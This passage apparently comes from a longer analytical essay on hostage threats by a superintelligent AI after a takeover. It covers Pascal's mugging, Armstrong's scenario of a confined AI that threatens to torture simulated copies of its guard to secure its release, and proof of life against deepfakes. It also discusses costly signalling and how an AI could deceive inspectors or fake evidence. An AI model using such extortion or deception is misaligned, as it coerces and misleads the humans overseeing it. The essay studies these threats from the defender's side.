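Another option is to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) defends a cutoff on the ground that tiny probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but describes the cutoff's exact position as somewhat arbitrary. Hiller and Hasan's mugger raises the further difficulty that any substantial risk can be divided into tiny ones. The chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal would be unwise to ignore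 all of these chances.

Ignoring every probability below a cutoff also helps little here, because the relevant probabilities aren't small enough to ignore. If an AI claims to hold ten million hostages, a 1 in 7,000 chance that the claim is true is enough to make meeting its demand worthwhile. It may be reasonable to ignore a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that a stranger is a magician, but a government that ignored every 1 in 7,000 chance of a disaster would have to abandon many ordinary safety measures.

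### Equal and opposite stakes

For every mugger who will kill people unless he is paid, one can imagine another who will kill as many people if the first is paid. Hiller and Hasan argue that such possibilities cancel each other out. In their dialogue, a stranger asks how Pascal knows that somebody else in the alley won't give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. As far as Pascal can tell, neither prospect is more likely than the other, and the mugger's trick is to draw attention to only one of them.

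Yudkowsky doubts that they cancel exactly. The stranger's threat to kill people if he isn't paid must make that outcome at least slightly more likely than the opposite, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, a slight difference is enough to decide the matter. Hiller and Hasan reply that the stranger's testimony shouldn't raise Pascal's belief at all, given what his demand suggests about his powers.

This defence seems to work better against magicians than against AIs. Hiller and Hasan apply it to scenarios that would overturn what Pascal knows about the world, not to ordinary dangers such as being knocked out in the alley, which is less likely if he moves away. A superintelligence that has seized power is a known danger with a recognisable motive for extortion. A second AI could hurt ten million people because the counterparty refused to be extorted, but it is much harder to see why it would.

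There is, however, a realistic opposite stake in the encouragement that paying gives to later hostage-takers. In the payment rule, this was the cost *F*, which has to be added to the demand. Suppose that paying creates a probability *q* that another AI will do harm of the same size, *H*, to people it would otherwise have left alone or never created. Then *F* is *q* × *H*. In the running example, where paying reduces the chance of harm to real hostages by 0.7, the rule becomes

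0.7 × *p* × *H* > *D* + *q* × *H*

Dividing both sides by *H* gives

0.7 × *p* > *D*/*H* + *q*

Claiming more hostages only shrinks *D*/*H*, which is already tiny. If the counterparty thinks there is a 5% chance that the hostages are real, it should refuse whenever *q* is above 3.5%, even if the AI claims to hold a trillion of them. This calculation is an inference, and it assumes that the later harm would be as large as the harm now threatened. That may be wrong if few AIs could carry out a threat on such a scale. But the calculation shows that a large claimed number is a much weaker reason to comply when complying could lead to more victims.

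*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) argues that Yudkowsky's version is not a problem for anyone who commits in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This commitment doesn't resolve Bostrom's version, because his mugger offers a reward.

### How many people could the AI really run?

An AI needs hardware and energy to emulate people, which limits how many hostages it can hold. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an emulation needed the same, an AI with one gigawatt of power could run at most 50 million people at normal human speed. Nobody knows how much power an emulation would actually need. The limit would be 50,000 people if each needed a thousand times as much power as a brain, and 50 billion if each needed a thousandth as much.

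An outsider might estimate the AI's energy supply from its heat output, without access to its software, because a computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The software's efficiency is much harder to guess, particularly if a superintelligence wrote it. A careful counterparty would therefore have to set a generous upper limit on the number of hostages the AI could be running.

Such a limit rules out a claim of 3^^^^3 people, unless the AI also claims to have access to another universe. That is the magician's claim, and the leverage penalty applies to it in full. The limit helps much less against believable numbers. At the same rate of harm as before, 50 million hostages would put 500,000 at stake and lower the threshold to 1 in 35,000. The limit also cannot distinguish an AI that holds hostages from one that is bluffing, since a clever bluffer would work out what the counterparty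 considered possible and claim slightly less.

The total amount of experience is a better measure than the number of hostages, because an AI could run twice as many people at half the speed on the same hardware. An AI could also threaten to hurt people later, on computers it has not yet built, so the limit on such a threat depends on what the AI might eventually control. Yudkowsky very loosely estimates that all the galaxies within reach could support the equivalent of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. An AI that the counterparty can keep confined to one building could run far less experience than one that is free to expand.

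### When the counterparty may itself be a hostage

So far the threat has been aimed at other people. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described a version aimed at the person who receives it. An AI confined to a computer asks its human guard, Dave, to release it. If he refuses, it says, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It says each copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, have the same experiences he has had since, and be tortured only if that copy also refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

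The older philosophical argument behind this is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, a villain on a moon base, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a letter saying that its senders have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having the same experiences, including reading the same letter, and the senders will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil knows that the senders never lie. Elga argues that he should give himself a 50% chance of being the duplicate, and should surrender if he wants to avoid the risk of torture.

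Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but so does the duplicate. The duplicate also has every thought he has about how real his surroundings seem and how sure he feels of being the original. Elga compares Dr. Evil to a man locked in the boot of a car who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, with no memory of the first time. When the man wakes, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he can't work out the time from that, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

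To get from "uncertain" to exactly 50%, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. They make the duplicate whatever the result. When Al wakes up, he could be Al or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed either way. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10%.
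3. If he learned that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, it would still be 10%.

Together, the second and third claims imply that "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. The second claim then gives "Al and heads" 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". The total probability of being Al is therefore 45% + 5% = 50%.

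The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which Al wakes up if the coin lands heads and the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up learns exactly what the third claim describes. Elga says this person has learned nothing about the coin, because someone with Al's memories was going to wake up either way.

A critic could answer that this is true only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be either man. If he were 80% confident of being Al in the original case, learning the same fact should raise his probability of heads to 8/26, or about 31%. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) also criticises the derivation. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects to the principle itself. Weatherson argues that it confuses uncertainty, where there may be no definite probability to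 assign, with risk, where there is one. He also argues that such principles tend to produce incoherent beliefs in paradoxical cases. Both objections weaken the case for 50%, but neither gives Dr. Evil a way to tell that he is the original.

For an opaque AI, the bigger gap is that Dr. Evil trusts the letter. Elga applies his principle only to people in the same possible world, and explicitly rejects the idea that you should think yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as a normal person just because the two would feel the same. The principle therefore does not tell Dave how likely it is that any copies exist. If he gives that a probability of *p*, and the AI claims *N* copies, his chance of being one of them is

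*p* × *N*/(*N* + 1)

With *p* at 5%, a single copy gives Dave a 2.5% chance of being in the computer, and a million copies give him just under 5%. The chance never exceeds 5%, so the AI gains almost nothing by claiming more copies. This assumes that Dave's own existence is not evidence of how many copies there are. On a rival view, finding yourself in a situation is evidence that many people are in it. A large enough number of copies would then make Dave nearly certain that he was one, and anyone who reasoned this way would be as easy to exploit as Pascal.

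Dave has good reasons to keep *p* low. Some readers who replied to Armstrong doubted that an AI could reconstruct a person from conversations over a text terminal, and one compared it to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. Others doubted that a confined AI would have the computing power to run millions of accelerated copies, and one said the AI could not prove it had made any. These doubts are weaker after a takeover, when the AI would have more hardware and might be able to scan brains. They might not apply at all if the AI were threatening another AI whose program it had stolen, since copying a program is easy.

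An AI that cannot make an exact copy of Dave might still create people who believe they are guards talking to an AI. Dave could then be one of them, with invented memories. Elga sets this possibility aside by assuming that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, but a superintelligence might be able to. If Dave is such a person, his beliefs about how much hardware the AI has, or what a terminal can transmit, may also be false.

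One reader proposed that Dave, the guard, answer the AI by promising that if humans ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would run far more copies of him in this situation and reward those that refused. If he expected to keep the promise, he would be more likely to be a copy awaiting a reward than one awaiting torture. Like the AI's threat, the promise depends on computers that Dave cannot inspect, and nobody has yet built the ones his promise needs.

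## Can images, conversations or inspections prove that hostages are alive?

A counterparty that doesn't want to act on probabilities alone could ask the AI for evidence. When the hostage-taker is human, families and police usually ask for proof of life, meaning evidence that the captive is alive and held by the hostage-taker. Photographs and phone calls are suited to biological captives, but they can't show whether a program is conscious.

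### How proof of life works between people

The best-known proof of life is a photograph of the captive holding that day's newspaper. Unless somebody has altered the picture, the captive was alive when the newspaper came out. An undated picture could be years old. Al-Qaeda had held Warren Weinstein, a US government contractor, in Pakistan for more than two years when it released a video of him. According to The Forward's *Warren Weinstein's Family Wants Proof Al Qaeda Captive Is Alive*, his family replied that the video did not prove he was alive, because nothing showed when it was filmed, and asked for "date-specific confirmation".

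A live call rules out old recordings, because the captive has to respond to what the caller has just said. It doesn't rule out an impostor with a similar voice, so the caller can also ask something only the captive would know, such as the name of a long-dead pet. GoTranscript's *Family Seeks Two-Way Contact, Proof of Life in Kidnapping*, a transcript of a news broadcast, recommends that the family ask such questions in a spontaneous live conversation. If the answers come by letter or text message, the kidnapper might have collected them before the captive died. Asking an unexpected question each time makes this harder.

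CREST's *Proof of life or death* points out that a hostage video can show someone was alive when it was filmed, but not what is likely to happen to them.

### What generative AI has changed

In a virtual kidnapping, criminals demand a ransom for someone they have not kidnapped. The FBI's public notice *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (5 December 2025) warns that these criminals now alter photographs from social media and send them to relatives as proof of life. Close inspection often reveals mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo, or a body with the wrong proportions. Some criminals send the photographs in disappearing messages to give the family little time to inspect them.

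The FBI advises families to save a copy of any such picture, agree on a code word in advance, and try to reach the supposed captive before considering payment. Reaching the captive is probably the best test, since a virtual kidnapper can't stop them from answering the phone. But an AI that controlled the telephone network could block the call or answer it in the person's voice.

The same doubts arose two months after the notice, when Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, vanished from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on the night of 31 January 2026. News organisations began receiving ransom notes. In a video addressed to the kidnapper, the family said they were ready to talk but needed to know that she was alive, and Savannah Guthrie noted how easily people can manipulate voices and images. Heith Janke, the head of the FBI's Phoenix office,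 told reporters that investigators could no longer trust a video as proof of life because of advances in AI. *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated* (Ortutay and White, 2026) reports both statements and adds that police had not said they had received any deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of her, so video had lost much of its value as evidence even without a known fake in this case.

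The first note, which a local television station received on 2 February, said that Nancy Guthrie was safe and demanded $4 million in bitcoin. Its writer refused further contact, which ruled out a live call. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie case*, the note also mentioned a smart watch on the bedroom floor and a broken floodlight behind the house. If accurate, these details might show that the writer had been at the house or had spoken to somebody who had, but not that she was alive. A second note, four days later, said that she had died shortly after her abduction.

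Investigators have given differing accounts of these messages. Winter and Gorman (2026), in *Exclusive-FBI determines Nancy Guthrie kidnapping notes to be fakes, source says*, quoted an unnamed FBI official as saying on 30 June that the bureau believed none of the ransom notes were genuine. The next day, the FBI publicly dismissed some of the notes but said that others might be real. FOX 10 Phoenix, citing Reuters, reported that the FBI had tested the first note by sending a small amount of cryptocurrency to the account it named, and that nobody had taken the money. A real kidnapper might also have left it alone, for fear that police would trace it. Guthrie was still missing in late November, and IBTimes Australia's *Former FBI Agent Calls Sheriff's Dark Web Remark Very Troubling* reported that police had charged nobody and had not publicly identified a suspect.

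### How well can people and software spot fakes?

In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second silent clips of a person speaking, some real and some made by seven recent video generators. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They did worst with the generator LTX 2.3 when it started from a still image of a real person, which is what a fake kidnapper would probably have. They caught 25.2% of those fakes but called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart.

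Software did poorly as well. The researchers tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of fakes. They scored each one by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than chance. One detector that scored 94.3% on an older test scored 49.8% on the new clips, and the best reached 69.7%. Retraining the most promising detector on clips from one of the new generators raised its average from 76.0% to 82.3% on part of the collection, but retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 72.3%. A detector can evidently learn to recognise new fakes, but only if its developers have suitable examples. Nobody would have examples from a superintelligence's video generator unless the AI had already used it and somebody had caught the fake.

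Results also vary between studies. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that people detected 79% of videos generated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. Among the clips Shykula and colleagues used, those generated from an image were generally harder to detect. The two studies used different scenes and mostly different generators, so neither result establishes a general rule.

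In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgments of real and fake voices from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar 2021 study, but recognised only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. The spread of fakes seems to have made people more suspicious of real speech, which would make it harder for an AI with real captives to prove that it has them. The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time, but they warn that such detectors often fail on unfamiliar speech systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

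A listener may recognise a familiar voice without noticing that it is artificial. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that fakes combining video, sound and text are easier to detect than sound or text alone, which is a reason to prefer a video call to a phone call. It is not a very strong reason, since Müller and Choong mention a $25 million theft in which criminals used deepfakes on a video call.

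### How much should the evidence change the counterparty's mind?

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on how often a bluffer could produce it too. In the earlier population of 1,000 AIs with 50 holders, the counterparty starts with a 5% belief that any particular AI has hostages. Suppose it asks them all for the same proof of life. (The figures for the AIs are again invented.) Holders can supply it 95% of the time, and bluffers can fake it 2% of the time. On average, 47.5 holders and 19 bluffers pass, so the probability that an AI that passes has hostages is

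47.5 / (47.5 + 19) ≈ 71%

The likelihood ratio of this evidence is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. If bluffers could fake it 90% of the time, 855 of them would pass, and the probability would be

47.5 / (47.5 + 855) ≈ 5.3%

The ratio is now only 1.06, so the counterparty has learned almost nothing, even though holders supply exactly the same evidence as before.

A counterparty that starts from 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 to reach the earlier payment threshold of 1 in 7, or about 14%. The listening and viewing studies give a rough idea of whether human judgment could provide that. The table assumes that every holder sends a genuine recording, every bluffer sends a fake, and a person then judges the recording to be genuine. The last two columns are calculated from the studies' results.

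| Recording | Genuine ones accepted | Fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, all generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 | 7.8% |
| Video, LTX 2.3 from an image (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| Video from a written description (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 57% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| Video from an image (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 21% | 3.0 | 13.8% |
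| Voice, all systems (Müller and Choong) | 64.1% | 28.8% | 2.2 | 10.5% |
| Voice, commercial systems (Müller and Choong) | 64.1% | 38.7% | 1.7 | 8.0% |

None of these is enough to justify paying a ransom, even though the fakes were made with commercial and open-source tools rather than by a superintelligence. Relatives might spot fakes better than strangers, and a longer recording gives more chances to notice a mistake.

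The voice detector would do much better. If it were equally accurate on real and fake speech, a pass would raise belief from 5% to about 47%. But an AI with a copy of the detector could keep generating recordings until one passed, and then a pass would provide no evidence.

The counterparty also has to guess how good the AI is at faking. Suppose it thinks a bluffer's success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 90%. The average is 46%, which gives a belief of only 9.8%, much closer to the result for the skilled faker than for the clumsy one. To reach 1 in 7, the counterparty would have to put the chance that it faces a skilled faker below about 32%, which requires a lot of confidence in the limits of a superintelligence.

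Asking for more evidence of the same kind may not help. If a bluffer had an independent 2% chance of faking each test, passing two tests would raise belief to about 99%. But suppose that 2% of bluffers can fake anything and the rest can fake nothing. The 19 skilled bluffers who passed the first test will also pass the second, while a few more holders will fail by accident, so belief falls from 71% to 70%. A second test is useful only if it requires an ability the first one didn't.

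Failing to provide proof can also be informative. If an AI with hostages could supply the proof 95% of the time and a bluffing AI only 2%, an AI that failed to supply it would have about a 0.3% chance of having hostages. A bluffer would therefore want an excuse for not taking the test. It could refuse all contact, as the writer of the first Guthrie note did, although a real kidnapper might also do that to avoid detection.

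### Secret questions and live calls

A secret question can show that a human kidnapper's captive is alive because the kidnapper can access the captive's memories only by asking the captive. A superintelligence might be able to scan the captive's brain and look up the answer, or get it from an emulation of the captive. It might not need a scan for easier questions, because a good model of the person built from old messages and recordings could guess correctly. A correct answer would then show that the AI had captured the information, but not that the person was still alive, since the scan itself might have killed them.

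An accurate emulation of a captive could discuss this morning's news, remember a childhood argument and cry at the right moment, just as the captive would, so asking new or harder questions can't prove that the captive is alive. The emulation might itself be a person whom the AI could hurt, but that wouldn't show that the captive is alive either.

The person asking must also be able to recognise the right answer, so the secret usually exists outside the captive's head. The AI might have learned it by scanning a sister who knew it or reading a diary. A counterparty from another civilisation shares no memories with anybody on Earth, so it would have nothing to ask about.

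Sudden requests during a live call offer some protection against fakes made with present-day video generators, which can be too slow to respond. Shykula and colleagues needed about 3 minutes on one high-end chip to make a five-second clip with LTX 2.3, and about 33 minutes with a slower generator. Asking the captive to touch their left ear would catch anyone relying on those tools. But a superintelligence would probably have far more hardware and better software. Distance could also give it extra time, since a question sent from Mars to Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and the answer takes just as long to come back.

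### Evidence from the physical world

The counterparty might do better with evidence that the AI cannot produce by computation alone. Nobody seems to have studied how well these methods would work against a superintelligence, so the countermeasures described here are inferences.

The counterparty could point its own telescope or satellite at a place it knew before the takeover. If an AI says it is keeping ten thousand people in a certain valley, there should be roughly a megawatt of body heat, as well as food, water and sewage. If the valley is now a lake, the AI has lied or has moved them. Seeing heat and movement proves much less, since the AI could install heaters and have robots walk the streets. Faking this would be harder if the counterparty watched for years and expected to see children grow up, but the AI could block the view by putting a roof over the town. The observations might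 also be out of date, since a telescope 50 light years away would show the valley as it was 50 years ago.

Tissue samples provide better evidence of identity. If the DNA in a blood sample matches a hostage's record from before the takeover, the cells almost certainly come from that hostage, or from an identical twin or clone. But cells can survive in a freezer or a laboratory dish after the person has died. To check that the sample is recent, the counterparty could send a harmless mixture of rare substances for the captives to swallow, then look for traces in their blood. An AI without captives could try adding the mixture to blood it had grown itself. It could also keep a body alive after destroying the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, so even a perfect blood sample would not show that the person could still be hurt.

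Examining captives directly would be informative only if the inspectors controlled whom they saw. If a tenth of the supposed captives were lifelike robots that a medical examination would expose, examining 22 at random would find at least one robot about 90% of the time. If the AI chose the 22, the inspectors might find none. An AI with a hundred captives could also move the same people from building to building and present them as thousands. To rule this out, the inspectors would have to mark everyone they examined or see all the captives at once.

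How captives are treated is harder to check than how many there are. An AI could treat its captives well during the visit and badly afterwards, or claim to be torturing people whom it had only told to act frightened. Injuries would be evidence of earlier mistreatment, but the AI might be able to heal real ones or create convincing false ones. The inspectors could ask to take some captives home for a longer examination. If the AI agreed, it would give up some of its leverage, which could be a sign of sincerity. For simulated hostages, inspectors would need to examine computers instead of bodies.

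The AI could also interfere with the inspectors' equipment. A portable DNA analyser runs software, and its user normally trusts the result on the screen. A stethoscope or a glass thermometer gives the AI fewer ways to tamper with the result. Even with simple instruments, if the inspectors send their findings over the AI's communications network, the AI could alter the report before it reaches the counterparty.

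Inspectors who return in person don't have to report over a network, but the AI may have altered their minds. It might use drugs or brain surgery to give an inspector false memories of meeting ten thousand captives, which she would then report sincerely. It might also send back an imitation of her. The counterparty could send several inspectors separately and compare their accounts, but matching accounts would prove little if the AI had been able to tamper with all the inspectors.

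An artificial inspector has a similar weakness. The counterparty could compare the inspector's program before and after the visit, but the visit should add new memories, and the counterparty would have to work out whether those came from real people or from false signals fed to the inspector's sensors.

These possibilities are more serious the more the AI controls. A government that still has its own satellites, laboratories and territory might get strong evidence from a blood sample or a short visit, especially if the AI had little time to prepare. After a complete takeover, the AI might have built everything a visitor could see or touch. It might also take the visitor hostage.

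## Can the AI send a signal that a bluffer could not afford?

A photograph gives the counterparty little evidence if a bluffer can easily fake it. An act that requires a sacrifice would be much stronger evidence if the sacrifice were worthwhile only for an AI that has hostages. Economists call this costly signalling, and the standard account is about job applicants.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't affect productivity, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 in money and effort, and the more productive ones only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises anyone's wage by 1, but it costs the less productive applicants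 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75. So only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer is right to pay them more. The same is true for any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

The example works because education is easier to get for the applicants who are worth more to the employer, which Spence calls the critical assumption. If education were equally hard to get for everybody, everybody would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

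Spence was writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers can believe their signals only if a bluffer would find them harder to send. An AI that makes one enormous threat is in a similar position.

### Releasing a captive

Suppose an AI demands 10 and the counterparty will pay only if the AI first releases a healthy captive. (The figures for the AIs are invented, as before, and the small cost of making the claim is left out.) Releasing one costs a holder 2, because it loses some of its leverage. A bluffer has nobody to release, so it would have to make a convincing human, which costs it 50. A holder that releases a captive and collects the payment gains 8, while a bluffer that does the same loses 40. The signal separates them because

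cost to a holder < value of the demand < cost to a bluffer

or, in this case, 2 < 10 < 50. In the earlier population of 1,000 AIs, the 50 holders release someone and the 950 bluffers do not. The counterparty's belief that it is dealing with a holder therefore rises from 5% to near certainty when an AI releases a captive.

The signal also brings back the holders that had dropped out because the counterparty refused too often. A holder that loses 5 by carrying out the threat now expects to lose only 0.5 that way, because the counterparty pays and the holder then hurts its hostages one time in ten.

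Now suppose a bluffer can fake a convincing human for 5. If the counterparty believed the fake, the bluffer would come out 5 ahead, so all 950 bluffers would want to make one. The counterparty's belief that a given sender holds hostages would then fall back to 5%, and it would stop meeting the demand. The signal no longer separates holders from bluffers, because a bluffer gains more from a met demand than it spends on the fake.

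The signal still has some effect. As before, in one equilibrium some bluffers send a fake and the counterparty pays some of the time. A fake that costs 5 works like a claim that costs 5, so the counterparty pays half the AIs that release someone. If carrying out the threat costs a holder 5, it expects to gain 0.75 overall, so it still has a reason to take part.

A holder could also release more people. If a bluffer must spend 5 on every fake human, it spends 15 on three, while a holder loses only 6 by releasing three captives, so the signal works again. Four captives would also do, but releasing five would use up the whole value of the demand. Choosing the number of releases is like the employer choosing how much education to ask for. But a superintelligence that has worked out how to make one convincing human can probably make the next one with less. If the first takes 5 and each further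 one takes 0.5, a bluffer can make four for 6.5. No number of releases then separates a holder from a bluffer, because a bluffer still gains by faking four and a holder gains nothing by releasing five.

The holder's cost of 2 may also be too low. A released captive can describe the prison and perhaps help the counterparty find it. The AI could erase those memories first, but then the captive would be a poor witness to whether other captives exist.

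Holders don't always benefit from having a signal. Spence found that signalling can leave even productive applicants worse off. If three-quarters of applicants are productive and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.75. Once the employer expects education, productive applicants keep less than 1.5 after paying for it. Likewise, when holders are common enough for the counterparty to give in to every claim, a holder has no reason to release anybody. The counterparty does gain by insisting on a release, because it then stops giving in to bluffers.

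### Sinking costs and tying hands

Governments face a similar problem when they want a rival to believe that they would go to war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to convince the rival. A leader can sink costs by spending in advance, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later for backing down from a threat. The usual penalty is an "audience cost", such as the anger of voters who watched the leader give way. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders do not always behave as the models predict.

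An AI could sink costs by blowing up one of its own data centres where the counterparty can see it. This would be poor evidence that it holds hostages, because a bluffer would lose as much from the explosion as an AI with real hostages, and would want its demand met just as badly. The signal therefore fails Spence's critical assumption, which is that signalling costs less for those who have the quality being signalled. The explosion might show how badly the AI wants its demand met, but if the AI has thousands of data centres, it might not show even that.

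Tying hands is harder for an AI with no audience. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* how Schelling applied it to American threats of war in the 1950s. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon models a crisis in which audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on, so leaders gradually learn which of them prefers war to a settlement. A superintelligence that has taken over has no voters. If it never expects to deal with anyone again, it also has no partners whose trust it could lose. Even an AI with many partners could secretly spare its hostages and announce that it had hurt them, since its partners could not punish a retreat they did not see.

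The AI could instead commit itself in advance with a machine, like the timer on Alice's button. But a bluffer can set a timer to hurt its supposed hostages at noon without risking anything, because it has none. A penalty for failing to produce the hostages would deter it. Suppose the AI leaves something worth 20 with a third party, which will return it only if the AI shows its captives after the counterparty has paid. An AI that holds hostages can get its deposit back, while a bluffer collects 10 but loses the deposit, for a net loss of 10.

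A guarantee from the AI would work like a warranty on a used car, which is expensive to offer if the car is bad. It would need a third party that both sides trust and a reliable way to examine the captives after payment. If the counterparty could not check the captives before it paid, it is not obvious why it could check them later.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of signal that might suit an AI better, because neither depends on an audience. Instalment costs are fixed costs that the sender will incur over time, such as the upkeep of an American nuclear base in a country that the United States has promised to defend. Reducible costs are costs that the sender incurs now and can offset by carrying out the threat. One of Quek's examples is packing your bags before threatening to move out. Another comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Soviet intelligence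 reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. This was among the last intelligence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received before he proposed a settlement.

An AI could do something similar by building the computers on which it says it will make people suffer. Unlike releasing a captive, this would be evidence about what the AI will do after a refusal. But if the computers could do anything else, a bluffer could build them too and then use them for its own projects.

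Quek also ran experiments on how 1,707 American adults respond to the four kinds of signal. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale in sending the threat. At a cost of 10, every kind of signal made the threat more believable. At a cost of 2, only reducible costs did. The experiments measured what people found convincing, not whether they were right to be convinced, so they help somewhat in predicting how a human government would respond and very little in predicting how another AI would.

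### When silence counts against the AI

Another branch of economics studies senders who can prove the truth or withhold it, but cannot fake proof. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, such senders end up revealing everything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) describes the reasoning, which economists call unravelling.

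Suppose that each AI holds between 0 and 10,000 captives, can prove the number without giving anything up, and receives a larger payment the more captives the counterparty thinks it has. An AI with 10,000 will prove it. The counterparty can then infer that a silent AI has 9,999 or fewer, so an AI with 9,999 will also prove its number to avoid being mistaken for one with fewer. The same reasoning applies to 9,998, and so on down, until only AIs with no captives have a reason to stay silent.

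This depends on the counterparty being able to adjust its payment to every small change in its beliefs. Shishkin and colleagues study a receiver with only a few options. In a version of their example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer will take the seller's most profitable package only if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. Every seller with a quality above 1/2 can then prove only that. The average quality of these sellers is 3/4, so she takes that package from all of them, including the one whose product is barely above 1/2.

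A counterparty that can only pay or refuse might not learn exactly how many captives the AI holds. Suppose it will pay if it expects at least 7,500 captives, and it considers every number up to 10,000 equally likely. An AI with 5,100 captives then need only prove that it has more than 5,000. If it revealed the exact figure, the counterparty would refuse to pay. An AI with no captives still can't prove anything, so the counterparty can tell from its silence that it is bluffing.

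That inference can fail. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, mention three reasons from earlier research: proof may be expensive, the receiver may not know whether the sender has any, or the receiver may be too naive to draw conclusions from silence. They study senders who gain nothing by proving everything. For example, a buyer who proves exactly how much she values a product invites a monopolist to charge her that amount.

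An AI that proves where its captives are may prompt a rescue attempt or a missile strike. If revealing the location gave the counterparty a 30% chance of a successful attack, and the AI would lose 40 units of value in that attack, its expected loss would be 12. It would therefore stay silent if it stood to gain only 10 from the proof, just as a bluffer would. Proof might also reveal how its sensors work or how few guards it has.

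Uncertainty about which holders can prove their claims matters more when holders are common. Suppose half of all holders can prove their claims for free and do so, while the other half cannot. If 50 of the 1,000 AIs are holders, then 25 of the 975 that offer no proof have hostages, or 2.6%, so the counterparty can ignore all 975. If 300 are holders, the share rises to 150 of 850, or about 18%. That is above the threshold of 1 in 7, so the counterparty should pay an AI even if it offers no proof.

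A bluffer will say that providing proof is too dangerous. The counterparty can test this by proposing something safer, such as leaving one captive on an empty asteroid far from anything the AI owns. An AI that refuses every such proposal looks more and more like a bluffer. The refusals are more suspicious the more advanced the AI is, because a superintelligence should be better than a human kidnapper at returning a captive without being traced.

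### Why copies make bad samples

Releasing one captive proves only that the AI had that one, so the counterparty needs a way to infer whether the others exist. If the captives are biological humans, it can ask for a random sample. For example, if the AI claims to hold a whole town, the counterparty can pick ten names at random from an old register and ask for those people. An AI that holds only half the town has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having all ten. Barring fakes, the test works because a human body is in only one place and the AI can't produce someone it never caught.

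Suppose the hostages are emulations and the AI hands over all ten files. If they are genuine, the AI very probably has files for most of the town, but it may not be running any of them. An AI that keeps ten thousand files in storage and runs none could send the same ten about as easily as an AI that is running a million copies of each. The counterparty can therefore use the test to distinguish AIs that have the files from AIs that don't, but not to learn how many people are currently conscious.

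The files are equally weak evidence of how captives are treated. An AI could save a copy of a woman, mistreat her for a year, and then hand over the saved copy, who would truthfully report that nothing bad had happened to her. It could also mistreat one copy for a week and present her as typical of thousands that it never ran. A doctor may find traces of what happened to a human captive, who has only one past, but an AI can run copies of an emulated captive through many different pasts and choose which copy to show.

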